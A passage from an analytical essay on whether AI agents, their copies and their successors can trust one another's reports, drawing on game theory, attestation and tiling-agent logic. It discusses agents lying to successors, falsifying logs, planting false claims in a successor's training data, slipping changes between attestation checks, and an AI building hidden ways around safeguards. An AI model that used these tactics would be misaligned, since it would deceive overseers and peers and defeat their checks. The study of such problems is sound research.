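A program may change soon after it passes a check. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) points out that earlier attestation techniques for small networked devices examined a device's program only at the time of the check, so malicious software could arrive after one check, run, and be gone before the next. TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use".

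B could check A at random times, but could easily miss a brief change. If someone alters A for five minutes in an hour, one random check has a one-in-twelve chance of catching it, and ten independent checks would still miss it about 42% of the time. Hardware that records every change would be better, though the record helps only if B reads it while B can still act on it. No record can show whether developers will later retrain A or give it new instructions.

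This matters mainly for promises and for A's next reports. If A told the truth about the disk before the change, the report is still true afterwards.

Some people have proposed that two agents should bind themselves by building a third. A and B negotiate a decision procedure and together build an agent, C, that follows it, with each watching the construction. They then transfer their resources to C and shut down. To remove the incentive to hold resources back, they can program C to act for A alone if B fails to transfer its share, and for B alone if A fails to.

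A and B no longer have to predict each other's future behaviour, but each still has to be sure that the other didn't tamper with C or leave a secret copy of itself running. Somebody could also alter C later. Copies could easily agree on most of C's design, since either could serve as the template, but self-regarding copies would have to bargain over whose run C should favour.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

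If none of these checks is perfect, it matters how much two agents have to know about each other. Duclaux and colleagues model imperfect knowledge as *partial transparency*. Each program receives probabilities for which program in a known library its opponent is running, instead of the opponent's code. With full transparency, the correct program has probability 1, and with none, the probabilities are the same whatever the opponent runs.

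They adapt DUPOC and other programs to this setting by adding a level of caution, α. A program cooperates if the probability that it is facing an opponent it would cooperate with is at least α. Suppose B runs the adapted DUPOC with α at 0.8, and thinks A has a 50% chance of running the same program, a 30% chance of running tit for tat and a 20% chance of always defecting. B would cooperate with either of the first two, which have a combined probability of 80%, so B cooperates. If A turns out to always defect, B is exploited, which could never happen to the original DUPOC.

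Transparency is provably useless if each player can make its program act in any way without changing what the other player observes. If each player settles on one program, the only stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. Stiennon's AI, which showed DUPOC and then defected, had this ability.

Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments with eight short programs and a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner loses 1. They measured transparency, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that is removed by the information it receives. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so a transparency of 0.5 means receiving 1.5 bits on average. Some of the information made it hard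 to distinguish programs with similar behaviour, and the rest made it hard to distinguish programs with similar code. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution (α) | Information based on behaviour | Information based on code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
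| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With information based on behaviour and α at 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation became possible at 0.48. When Duclaux and colleagues simulated evolution, every population at or above this threshold ended up cooperating fully, while none below it did. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

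The clean thresholds depend on an unproven assumption in logic about how long certain proofs have to be. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but the more cautious programs can also cooperate in some ranges of low transparency. The exact numbers would be different for other programs, and nobody knows what they would be for language models. The experiments suggest that agents can cooperate without being certain of each other's programs, as long as they don't require that certainty.

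This is encouraging for copies, which start out knowing a lot about each other's programs. But no player in these experiments could forge the information that others received about it. Transparency here also concerns only which program the opponent runs, so two copies could score close to 1 without either knowing what the other has seen.

### Whether inspection only moves the trust elsewhere

All of these remedies require B to trust someone, whether the chip's manufacturer, the people with access to the machine, whoever keeps the logs, or the maker of the disk's error counter. So it might seem that inspection only ever moves the need for honesty from A to someone else.

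But moving the trust may be enough for B. The problem with A's message about the sound disk was that A would gain from lying. The disk's manufacturer has nothing to gain from B clearing that particular machine, and would lose customers if its counters gave false readings. B can therefore rely on the manufacturer's interests even if the manufacturer has no honesty disposition. If that isn't enough, B can look for a second, independent source. B can also check some things without relying on anyone's testimony, such as a mathematical proof.

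The argument is stronger if copies of the agent run the infrastructure. Suppose a third copy keeps the logs that B uses to check A. If the third copy would falsify a log whenever that helped its own run, B has to check it too, perhaps against logs that a fourth copy keeps. The checking has to end with a person, a device or a copy that B can rely on without a further check. In a data centre run entirely by copies with self-regarding goals, B may have none of these.

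### Whether inspection replaces honesty or verifies it

There is another reason to doubt that inspection can replace honesty. If B's proof that A sends "failing" only after a bad result also covers cases where A would gain by lying, then B has proved that A has an honesty disposition, at least when A reports on disks. The inspection only confirmed that disposition, and the proof would have been impossible without it.

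How far this objection applies depends on what B inspects. If B reads a signed value from the error counter, it doesn't matter whether A is honest. If B inspects A's goals and finds that A wants the data saved, B has verified that A has an instrumental motive to tell the truth. But if A is the only one who saw something, and A has a motive to lie about it and kept no record that B can check, B has to examine how A turns its observations into messages. The objection seems right in these cases. They also count against the claim that an honesty disposition matters only where the hearer can't check, because here B checks by confirming that A has the disposition.

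If A can't drop its reporting rule when B stops looking, the rule is an honesty disposition, because A will tell the truth even when a lie would serve it better. This is true even if A adopted the rule out of self-interest, so that B wouldn't ignore it. If A can drop the rule, B can rely on its proof only until A has a reason to do so.

In a language model, a reporting rule like this would be somewhere in the parameters, and nobody yet knows how to verify it there. Copies may have a partial substitute for verification. If B knows that it tells the truth even when doing so hurts its own goal, and A has the same parameters, B has some evidence that A would do the same in a similar situation. This gives a copy reason to trust another only if it is honest itself, since a copy that knows it would lie should expect the other to lie too.

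## Trust between an agent and its successors

An agent can't find out how its successor would behave by running its own parameters, as it could with a copy, because training has changed the parameters and perhaps the goals as well. The successor also acts last, often after developers have shut the earlier agent down, so nobody may be left to respond if it breaks the earlier agent's promises.

Inspection is also easier for the successor. It can read everything its predecessor left behind and run the old parameters on any input. The predecessor has to judge the successor before the successor starts work. It can't predict in detail what a more capable mind will do, so it has to reason about the successor in abstract terms. Fallenstein and Soares called this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection* in a 2015 report of that name.

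Abstract reasoning about a successor is sometimes enough to justify trusting it. *Vingean reflection*, an online article, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win. However, they had designed that search, whereas an agent that helps to train a neural network knows much less about how its successor will choose.

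### Notes for a successor whose goals may have changed

Suppose A's last job before shutdown is to leave a note saying which of two servers holds the company's only backup. Its successor, S, has time to work on only one server and can't find the backup without help. If S still wants the data to survive, it will repair the server that holds the backup. If training has altered S's goal, it will erase the backup to free the space. To A, a repaired backup is worth 3, an untouched one 2 and an erased one 0. The table shows A's average payoff.

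| | S has A's goal | S has an altered goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A leaves a true note and S believes it | 3 | 0 |
| A leaves a false note and S believes it | 2 | 2 |
| S ignores the note and picks a server at random | 2.5 | 1 |

Let *d* be the probability A assigns to S's goal having changed. A true note is then worth 3(1 − *d*) and a false one is worth 2, so A should lie if *d* is above 1/3. A can therefore have a motive to lie even when it thinks S probably still shares its goal. If an erased backup were worth −6 instead of 0, a true note would be worth 3 − 9*d*, and the threshold for lying would fall to 1/9.

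If S can read A's code and A's estimate of *d*, it also knows when A would lie, and it can infer the backup's location from a predictable lie. So when *d* is above 1/3, A's notes end up carrying no information, and S picks a server at random. This hurts an S that kept A's goal, because it would have repaired the backup but now finds it only half the time.

An honesty disposition wouldn't change this outcome, because an honest A could leave no note. When *d* is 1/2, A gets 1.75 from silence and 1.5 from a true note that S believes. For S to get the information, A would also need a disposition to volunteer it.

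S may not need the note if A's stored memory survives, so A would have to delete or falsify the memory as well. If A deletes the memory, S can infer that A didn't trust S, but S still doesn't know which server to repair.

Training data is a more powerful channel than notes. If A writes the text that S learns from, S may absorb a false claim without remembering where it came from, and so never think to check it. But if A can influence S's training, it may have little reason to deceive S, because it could instead try to ensure that S keeps A's goal, which lowers *d*.

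### Promises that a successor inherits

Suppose that B can give up computing time so that developers can finish training S. A promises that S will repay B, but A will be gone by then. If B refuses, B and S's side get 1 each. If B helps and S repays, they get 2 each. If B helps and S doesn't repay, S gets 3 and B gets 0. These are the payoffs of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, but here B chooses first and S sees B's choice.

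S moves last and gains a point by keeping everything, as the last mover does when two copies trade clues in turn. B therefore refuses to help unless it thinks S has a disposition to keep promises or will benefit later from repaying. If B thinks S will repay with probability *r*, helping is worth 2*r* to B and refusing is worth 1, so B should help only if *r* is above 1/2.

A's sincerity does little to raise *r*. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument about humans and a young AI in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They think people should treat the weaker AI and the superintelligence it becomes as different persons, so the first can't necessarily bind the second even if it wants to. Similarly, most adults don't feel obliged to keep promises they made at age four. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the analogy too far, but a mature mind decides whether an old promise binds it,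 and it knows much more than the child who made the promise.

Yudkowsky and Soares test the argument on a case where both sides badly want a deal. A lab has a young AI, and a reckless developer is two months away from building a rival that would destroy both humanity and the young AI. Even if the young AI could bind itself to a deal, the lab couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake about what the AI will become. In their analogy, the lab is like someone considering a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, so the purchase makes sense only if the car is more than 80% likely to work. The seller's assurances don't help, because dishonest sellers give the same ones. The AI could offer tools for reading its parameters, but the lab couldn't tell whether the tools worked. It could also help build safeguards, but an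 AI able to build strong safeguards could also build in a way around them.

A copy can judge better than the lab whether the young AI intends to keep its promise, because the copy knows how it would behave in the same position. But neither copy has been the successor, and their shared code is poor evidence of what further training will do.

Functional decision theory could make the deal work, as it did for the traveller in the desert, if B helps only when it can reliably predict that S will repay. The prediction has to distinguish successors that would repay from those that wouldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence concluding in hindsight that people would have released any AI, so it has no reason to reward them. S could conclude the same about B if B helped because it trusted A's word.

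S may also repay because it expects to need help again, but this motive lasts only as long as someone can withhold something S wants. Yudkowsky and Soares point to European powers that broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. A successor far more capable than B may be in the Europeans' position from the start.

### Parfit's nobleman

A person who expects to change can try to limit what the later person can do. The philosopher Derek Parfit describes such a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are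 essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks for her consent.

The young man relies on a legal document and on his wife, whose values he expects to stay the same, rather than on his older self to keep a promise. The plan fails if she keeps her word only when it suits her, since the man she promised can no longer hold her to it. Binding a changed self may therefore still require someone who is disposed to keep promises.

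Normally, someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. If the middle-aged man is the person who received this promise, he can release his wife by asking her to consent. If he is someone else, he has no more right to release her than a stranger does. Parfit thinks psychological connection, which comes in degrees, is what matters here, and the wife can reasonably feel that her commitment is to the young man.

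But if the middle-aged man is a different person, the young man's promises don't obviously bind him either. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same conclusion about a young AI. So A can't consistently tell B both to ignore S because S is somebody else and to count on S's payment because A has promised it.

A could copy the nobleman's plan by putting computing time under the control of software that transfers it to B on a fixed date, and that S can cancel only with B's agreement. If S breaks the software with probability *b*, and the transfer otherwise goes through, helping is worth 2(1 − *b*) to B, so B should help if *b* is below 1/2, whatever S's values are. But *b* is hard for B to estimate, because S is the more capable agent.

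It is also unclear whether A should bind S. The nobleman sees his later views as corruption, but developers may have changed S's goal because A's was faulty. A device that holds S to A's wishes works equally well whether the change corrupted the goal or fixed it.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent could try to prove that its successor will act well instead of binding it. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor.

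In a simple version, agent A acts only when it has a proof that the action is safe, and its successor S would follow the same rule with the same axioms. Building S is itself an action, so A needs a proof that building S is safe. A can't check S's future actions one at a time, because it doesn't know what they will be. It needs to prove the general claim that if S proves an action safe, the action is safe. Since S uses A's axioms, A would have to prove from those axioms that whatever they prove about safety is true. By Löb's theorem, A can do this only for statements that the axioms already prove. Because of this limit, called the *Löbian obstacle*, A could approve S's actions only where A's own axioms already proved them safe, and it would have to know which actions those were.

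An agent may be unable to rely on its successor's reports even when it knows they are honest. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it, using the same axioms. When the assistant reports that it has proved a statement, the machine knows that the report is correct, but it learns only that a proof exists and can't infer that the statement is true. It has to check the proof line by line, although it already knows that the proof will pass.

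A can avoid the obstacle by using stronger axioms than S. If A has an extra axiom stating that S's axioms prove only true statements, it can trust S's proofs. But S's own successor must then have still weaker axioms. An agent that starts with a hundred such extra axioms, each about the system below it, can have only a hundred generations of successors.

Designers could also program the machine to accept "this statement has a proof" wherever it would accept the statement itself. Weaver shows that this isn't enough, because the machine might prove "either the action is safe or there is a proof that it is safe" without being able to prove either half. He therefore adds a new term to the axioms, *assertible*, which roughly means having a perfect rational justification. The enlarged system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, but it has no general rule that whatever is assertible is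 true, so it avoids the problem raised by Löb's theorem. The machine can then act on whatever it proves to be assertible. Weaver shows that if the original axioms are true, the machine never proves a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible, but the designers have to accept that guarantee on the machine's behalf.

Other researchers have weakened the agent's knowledge of itself. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), agents don't always know whether they know something, and Löb's theorem can't be derived for their beliefs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers replacing proofs with heuristic estimates. An estimator that trusted itself would revise an estimate if it learned that a good argument for doing so existed, even without seeing the argument. Nobody yet understands such estimators well enough to say whether this would work.

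### Trust without proof

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that logical certainty is an illusion for an agent in the world. The agent has to assume how likely its observations are and how reliable its memory is, so its proofs about its surroundings are no better than statistical estimates. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect real AIs to rely on proofs either, and treat proof as a stand-in for reasoning in general.

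In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. They say an earlier agent trusts a later one if it wouldn't modify the later one given the chance. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which means they do what they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation.

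Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the flip, being willing to pay is worth $45 on average. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses the agent $10, but an updateless agent still pays. Such an agent keeps the commitments its earlier self would have wanted, even if it never promised anything. This helps an agent trust its successor only if the successor has the same goal, because a successor with a different goal would use that goal to work out which commitments it would have wanted to make.

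Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming that outcomes depend only on its outward behaviour. The proof is easy if the agent chooses its whole policy at once, but then it doesn't have to trust a later self. They also consider an agent closer to A's position, which makes one choice at a time and knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. The proof for this agent requires stronger assumptions. Each modification can change only one future choice, and the agent must know how good that choice will be without knowing what it is. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note, relaxes the assumption that the agent knows this value. If the agent misjudges it, a modification can look better than leaving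 itself alone by at most the size of the error. The note doesn't show that the error shrinks as the agent learns.

More recently, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic check on successors that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof constructs a successor that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. The construction depends on unequal inspection, because the successor contains the check that is supposed to judge it.

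Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a single check, the result is close to a classical theorem by Henry Rice about what programs can determine about other programs. A predecessor can still be safe by rejecting every successor it can't verify, as long as it accepts missing some good ones. A check can also avoid the problem by testing a limited number of candidates for a limited time, but it then guarantees only the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers true performance, so a line of agents could get steadily worse even though each successor tested well. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited horizon.

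### Whether preserving the goal makes honesty unnecessary

If A is certain that S shares its goal, *d* is 0 in the backup game, and a true note is worth 3 while a false one is worth 2. S doesn't need to promise to finish A's work either, since it wants the same result. S may abandon A's plan after learning something new, but A should want that too.

Preserving A's goal does not help B, however, unless B shares it. If S inherits the goal intact, it also inherits any reason A would have had not to repay. Preservation can even create conflict if the goal is self-regarding, because S's goal is then for its own run to succeed, not A's.

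A usually cannot be certain that its successors will keep its goal. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the formal results on goal preservation are conditional and concern idealized agents, while experiments have found that alignment-related outcomes can shift over a limited number of updates. The effect of longer sequences of updates is an open question. If each update has a 5% chance of permanently altering the goal, the chance that it has changed after eight updates is about 34%. In the backup game, A would then tell the truth to its immediate successor but have a motive to lie in a note that only the eighth successor will read.

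Reports from the successor, S, to the agent, A, may matter more than reports from A to S. Before handing over, A can ask S what it wants. If S's goal has been altered, S has a motive to say that nothing has changed, and A may be unable to check the answer. To argue that coordination doesn't require honesty, one has to rule out exchanges like this.

An honesty disposition in S would help if it survived the training that changed S's goal, because an honest S that knew its own goals would tell A about the change when asked. Suppose that the goal changes in 20% of cases and that S loses its honesty in 10%. If the two are independent, S is both altered and willing to lie in only 2% of cases. If S loses its honesty only when its goal changes, the figure is 10%. If S was honest only as a means to A's goal, it stops being honest whenever that goal changes, and asking S gives A no protection.

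## How differences between copies weaken their reports

A successor may mislead its predecessor because training has changed its goal. Copies that run side by side can also develop reasons to mislead each other, often without retraining. The table lists the ways two copies can differ, from shallowest to deepest.

| Difference | Example | Motive to mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate observations | A examined a disk while B read invoices | None, if they share a goal and agree on what to do with the facts |
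| Accumulated memory | A remembers a week of false alarms | Possible, if A expects B to act wrongly on the truth |
| Assigned roles | A must finish a job and B must save computing time | Yes, where the roles conflict |
| Self-regarding goals | Each wants its own run to succeed | Yes, where the runs compete |
| Further training | Developers retrain A for other work | Possible, if the training changes A's goals or beliefs |
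| Tampering | An intruder rewrites A's instructions | Yes, if the intruder wants B deceived |

The deeper differences also make it harder for B to check A's reports. If training or an intruder has altered A's parameters, B can't predict A's behavior by running its own, and the same change may have removed any honesty A had.

### How much a biased copy can credibly report

Two copies with different roles may still want nearly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a speaker can tell a hearer when their goals differ slightly and the hearer can't check what the speaker says.

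Suppose A looks after a job and knows what share *t* of tonight's computing pool it needs, where *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. B runs the pool, can't inspect the job, and must choose a share *a* to give it. B loses (*a* − *t*)², so it wants to give the job exactly what it needs. A loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)², so it always wants the job to get *b* more than it needs, perhaps because A's role makes it value a safety margin.

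A can't credibly report *t* exactly. If B believed A's figures, A would add *b* to each. If B then subtracted *b*, A would add 2*b*, and so on. But A can credibly say which of several ranges *t* falls in, because claiming the next range up would often get it far more than it wants. Crawford and Sobel showed that equilibrium reports always amount to naming a range.

The ranges can't be of equal length. B responds to each message by choosing the midpoint of the range. When *t* is exactly on the boundary between two ranges, A has to be indifferent between the two messages, so its ideal share, *t* + *b*, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. This works out only if each range is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* ranges and the shortest has length *ℓ*, their lengths add up to

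*Nℓ* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

Since *ℓ* must be positive, *N* different messages can be credible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

If *b* is 0.01, the expression comes to 0.84 for seven messages and 1.12 for eight, so A can use at most seven. If *b* is 0.05, it comes to 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so A can use at most three. These cover needs of 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1, so the top message covers more than half of all cases. If *b* is 0.25, it comes to exactly 1 for two messages, which is too high, so A is left with a single message that tells B nothing.

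These are upper limits. Babbling, in which the messages carry no information, is also an equilibrium for every value of *b*, as *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) notes for cheap talk in general. But both copies do better on average with more ranges, so they prefer the same equilibrium.

Language models don't seem to report ranges by default. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight models in A's position with values of *b* up to 0.12, and they mostly stated the true value plus *b*. When *b* was 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. When *b* was 0.12, the messages of the seven models that followed the required format carried about 4.5 times as much information as the best equilibrium allows. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. However, the strongest reasoning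 models usually stated a correct range once they were told how many ranges there should be.

This is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, because the hearer in the experiment was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages and could undo the added *b*. With such a hearer, a vague message leaves the speaker worse off than an exact one. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that their results don't show what the models would do where vagueness benefits the speaker.

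### Misleading a sibling for the common good

Copies that share a goal can have the same trouble if they disagree about the facts. Suppose a monitor estimates what share of the company's data is at risk, and B has to decide what share to move. Both copies want B to move exactly the share at risk, and each copy's loss is the square of B's error. Only A sees the monitor. After a week of false alarms, A thinks the reading is right 55% of the time and random otherwise, while B thinks it is always right. *Confidence and Competence in Communication* (Kawamura, 2013) analyses such disagreements, assuming that each side knows what the other believes.

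If B learns that the reading is 0.9, B will move 90% of the data. A thinks the best share to move is 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.5, or 72%, because the share at risk averages 0.5 when the monitor is wrong. So their shared goal alone gives A a reason to understate the reading. B expects this, so when A reports a moderate reading, B suspects that the true one is higher. A then has to understate the reading further to get the same response.

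In equilibrium, A can use at most three messages, and the middle one covers every reading from 1/12 to 11/12. B would do better to ask only whether the reading is above one half, because A can't tone down a yes or a no. B expects an average loss of 0.021 with the yes-or-no question and 0.048 with the three messages. If A instead trusted the monitor more than B did, A would exaggerate, and B would discount A's more extreme reports.

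*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) studies an adviser and a decision maker who have the same preferences but start with different best guesses. Suppose the guesses differ by *μ*, and both give weight *ρ* to a new piece of evidence and the rest to their original guess. After both see the evidence, their guesses still differ by (1 − *ρ*)*μ*, which falls to zero if the evidence is conclusive. This remaining difference works like the *b* in the job example. If two copies start 0.2 apart and give the evidence a weight of 0.75, they still disagree by 0.05.

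In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser can't falsify evidence but can withhold it, and does so when the evidence goes against its opinion. The decision maker therefore treats silence as a sign of such evidence, even when the adviser has found nothing. So a copy that never says anything false can still lose another copy's trust by reporting selectively.

An agent's temptation to hide evidence depends partly on whether it has seen that evidence yet. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show roughly that when two agents, A and B, start with different beliefs, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other closer to its own view on average. So before A has looked at the evidence, it should want B to see all of it. A has a reason to hide something only when it finds evidence that would move B in a direction A thinks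 is wrong. Copies could therefore agree to share their records before either has looked at them.

Copies can also resolve such disagreements more easily than people can. If A and B have the same parameters, they should draw much the same conclusions from the same evidence, so A can send B its log of false alarms. The disagreement is likely to last only if A has no log, B doubts that the log is genuine, or further training has changed how one of them weighs evidence.

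### Copies that are similar but not identical

When two self-interested copies trade clues, sending a true clue is cooperating, and exact copies may cooperate because they expect to make the same choice. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* examines whether cooperation is still possible when the players differ somewhat. Each player submits a program, and the programs receive only a single number measuring how differently they make the decision at hand.

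In the simplest strategy, a program cooperates if the number it receives is at or below its threshold, and otherwise defects. The number is the gap between the two programs' thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each program. Suppose the noise is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and both thresholds are 1. Then the gap is zero, neither program receives a number above 1, and both always cooperate.

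Now suppose A lowers its threshold by *x*, where *x* is at most 1/2. This opens a gap of *x*, so B's program cooperates with probability 1 − *x*. A's own program sees the larger number and also has a lower threshold, so it cooperates with probability 1 − 2*x*. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, A gets 2 points when B cooperates and 1 point when it defects itself, for an average of

2(1 − *x*) + 2*x* = 2.

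A neither gains nor loses by lowering its threshold, so mutual cooperation is only a weak equilibrium. If the payoff were 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for lone defection, A's average payoff would be 3 − *x*, and lowering the threshold would leave A worse off.

If the noise is spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, and the payoff for mutual cooperation is at least 2, there are two kinds of equilibrium. Either both thresholds are zero or lower and both programs always defect, or both players submit the same positive threshold, no higher than the maximum noise. If the noise instead follows a bell curve, with the standard payoffs, the shared threshold can't be higher than the most likely amount of noise, so the programs cooperate at most half the time.

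Cooperation of this kind declines gradually as copies diverge. If the thresholds drift to 1 and 0.9 by accident, with the noise spread evenly between 0 and 1, the programs cooperate 90% and 80% of the time. Programs that cooperate only with an exact match would both defect. Similarity also makes it easier to settle on a fair outcome. In symmetric games where each player's action contributes separately to the payoffs, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, under some conditions on the measure of difference. This rules out unequal bargains such as the one that gives one program 2.4 and the other 1.2.

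The researchers also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection scores −5. Pairs of networks that started from random parameters and took turns learning the best response to each other generally ended up defecting, with an average score of −5.26 over 26 runs. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. These networks cooperated almost fully at first, but cooperated less as they trained against each other. They ended up partially cooperating in 26 of the runs, and the average score over all 28 was −2.77.

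To use this method, copies would need a trustworthy measure of the right kind of difference. A comparison of parameters would find no difference between two copies with conflicting instructions, though they might behave quite differently. Even a good measure would only give B more confidence that A will treat B as B treats A.

### What an honesty disposition restores

Suppose A's role gives it a reason to exaggerate what its job needs, B can't check A's report, and the two are too different for B to infer A's honesty from its own. The table compares what they lose by talking in ranges with what A would lose if B knew it had an honesty disposition.

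| *b* | Usable messages | B's average loss | A's average loss | A's average loss if it is honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 | 0.0025 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.1458 | 0.0625 |

If A is honest, B loses nothing. A still doesn't get its extra share, but it does much better than before because B no longer has to guess. So A would choose to be honest if it had to choose before learning what the job needs. Once it knows, it would rather add *b*, so an intention to be truthful isn't enough and A needs a disposition it can't drop.

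B may still misuse the information it gets from honest reports. Suppose A is right about the monitor in the other example. If the monitor is right 55% of the time and B acts on every reading, the copies lose 0.075 on average, slightly less than the 0.083 they would lose if A said nothing. If the monitor is right 40% of the time, they lose 0.1, so A's true reports do harm. Kawamura points out that a speaker in this position may prefer not to communicate at all. But A could also tell B how unreliable the monitor is. If B believed this, the loss would fall to 0.07. B has more reason to believe it if it knows that A is honest.

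An aversion to lying that A sometimes overrides is less useful. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds to Sobel and Crawford's model a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The speaker stays close to the truth if the penalty is large but exaggerates heavily if it is small, sending the same highest messages in many different cases. The hearer expects the exaggeration and corrects for it, so a speaker who told the plain truth would be understood to mean something lower. A copy with only a mild aversion to lying could therefore have to keep exaggerating to a sibling, even though the sibling isn't fooled.

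It also matters whether A dislikes saying false things or causing false beliefs. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, separate the two in a model where the available language doesn't quite fit the facts. Suppose the copies report faults with a standard list of severity codes, and the code prescribed for a certain fault makes it sound worse than it is. A copy that cares mostly about literal truth sends the prescribed code anyway, while one that cares mostly about not misleading B sends a milder code so that B judges the fault correctly.

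In this model, a speaker that is averse to misleading the hearer can reveal nearly everything if it also has a tiny aversion to literal falsehood, but it then exaggerates without limit and loses a lot of utility. Among the arrangements that reveal nearly everything, those with the smallest losses combine a strong aversion to misleading with some tolerance for literal falsehood. For copies that have to use a clumsy reporting format, an honesty disposition should therefore mainly concern what the receiving copy will come to believe.

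### Removing the difference or the secrecy

Developers could instead resynchronise the copies by restarting them all from one snapshot, with the same parameters, instructions and memory. This removes the effects of separate memories and further training, and also those of tampering if the snapshot itself is untampered. It doesn't remove self-regarding goals, which are in the snapshot, or differences in role, which return as soon as somebody assigns roles again. The copies also lose whatever they have learned since the snapshot unless they report it first, and those reports may be unreliable because the copies have already diverged.

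Resynchronising also removes differences of opinion that may be useful. Che and Kartik find that an adviser who disagrees with the decision maker works harder to find evidence, because they expect it to prove them right. A decision maker choosing among many advisers therefore does best with one who disagrees at least a little, even though that adviser will sometimes withhold evidence.

Merging memories keeps what the copies have learned, and should largely settle any disagreement that came from different evidence. This works even when their roles conflict, as long as the record is complete and genuine. But a deceptive copy can choose what to record or where to look. Merging also takes a lot of work in large groups. If each of a thousand copies reads every other copy's memory, that makes 999,000 readings, though a shared log would reduce the number.

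Checking a sample of reports takes less work than checking all of them. Suppose A gains *g* from a lie that B doesn't check and loses *f* from one that B does, and B checks a fraction *q* of A's reports at random. A then gains from lying, on average, only if (1 − *q*)*g* is greater than *qf*. If A gains 1 point from an unchecked lie and loses 9 from a checked one, B has to check only one report in ten. Kartik lists random audits among the sources of lying costs, so sampling can give a copy with no scruples an external reason not to lie.

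Copies that deal with each other repeatedly could also punish a lie by ignoring the liar afterwards. The threat is weak if both would rather forgive the lie and keep communicating. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies arrangements that hold up even when both sides could agree to drop the punishment. In Sobel and Crawford's setting, the hearer gets more of the benefit of truth-telling under these arrangements than the speaker does.

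Both sampling and punishment require that someone can find out the truth later and that A still has something to lose. Suppose A walked down a corridor alone, kept no record of what it saw, and will shut down after its report. B then has no memory to merge and can't check the report or punish A afterwards. If A's role gives it a reason to say the corridor was blocked, B can rely on A's report only if A is honest.

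## How instances of current language models deal with one another

Much of the evidence on whether today's models would lie when nobody could find out comes from situations where a lie would gain the speaker little. If instances tell each other the truth in those situations, the cause may be an honesty disposition, a common interest, or a habit from training. Developers train models to help whoever writes to them, and a model may answer another agent in the same way without weighing what it stands to gain.

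### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

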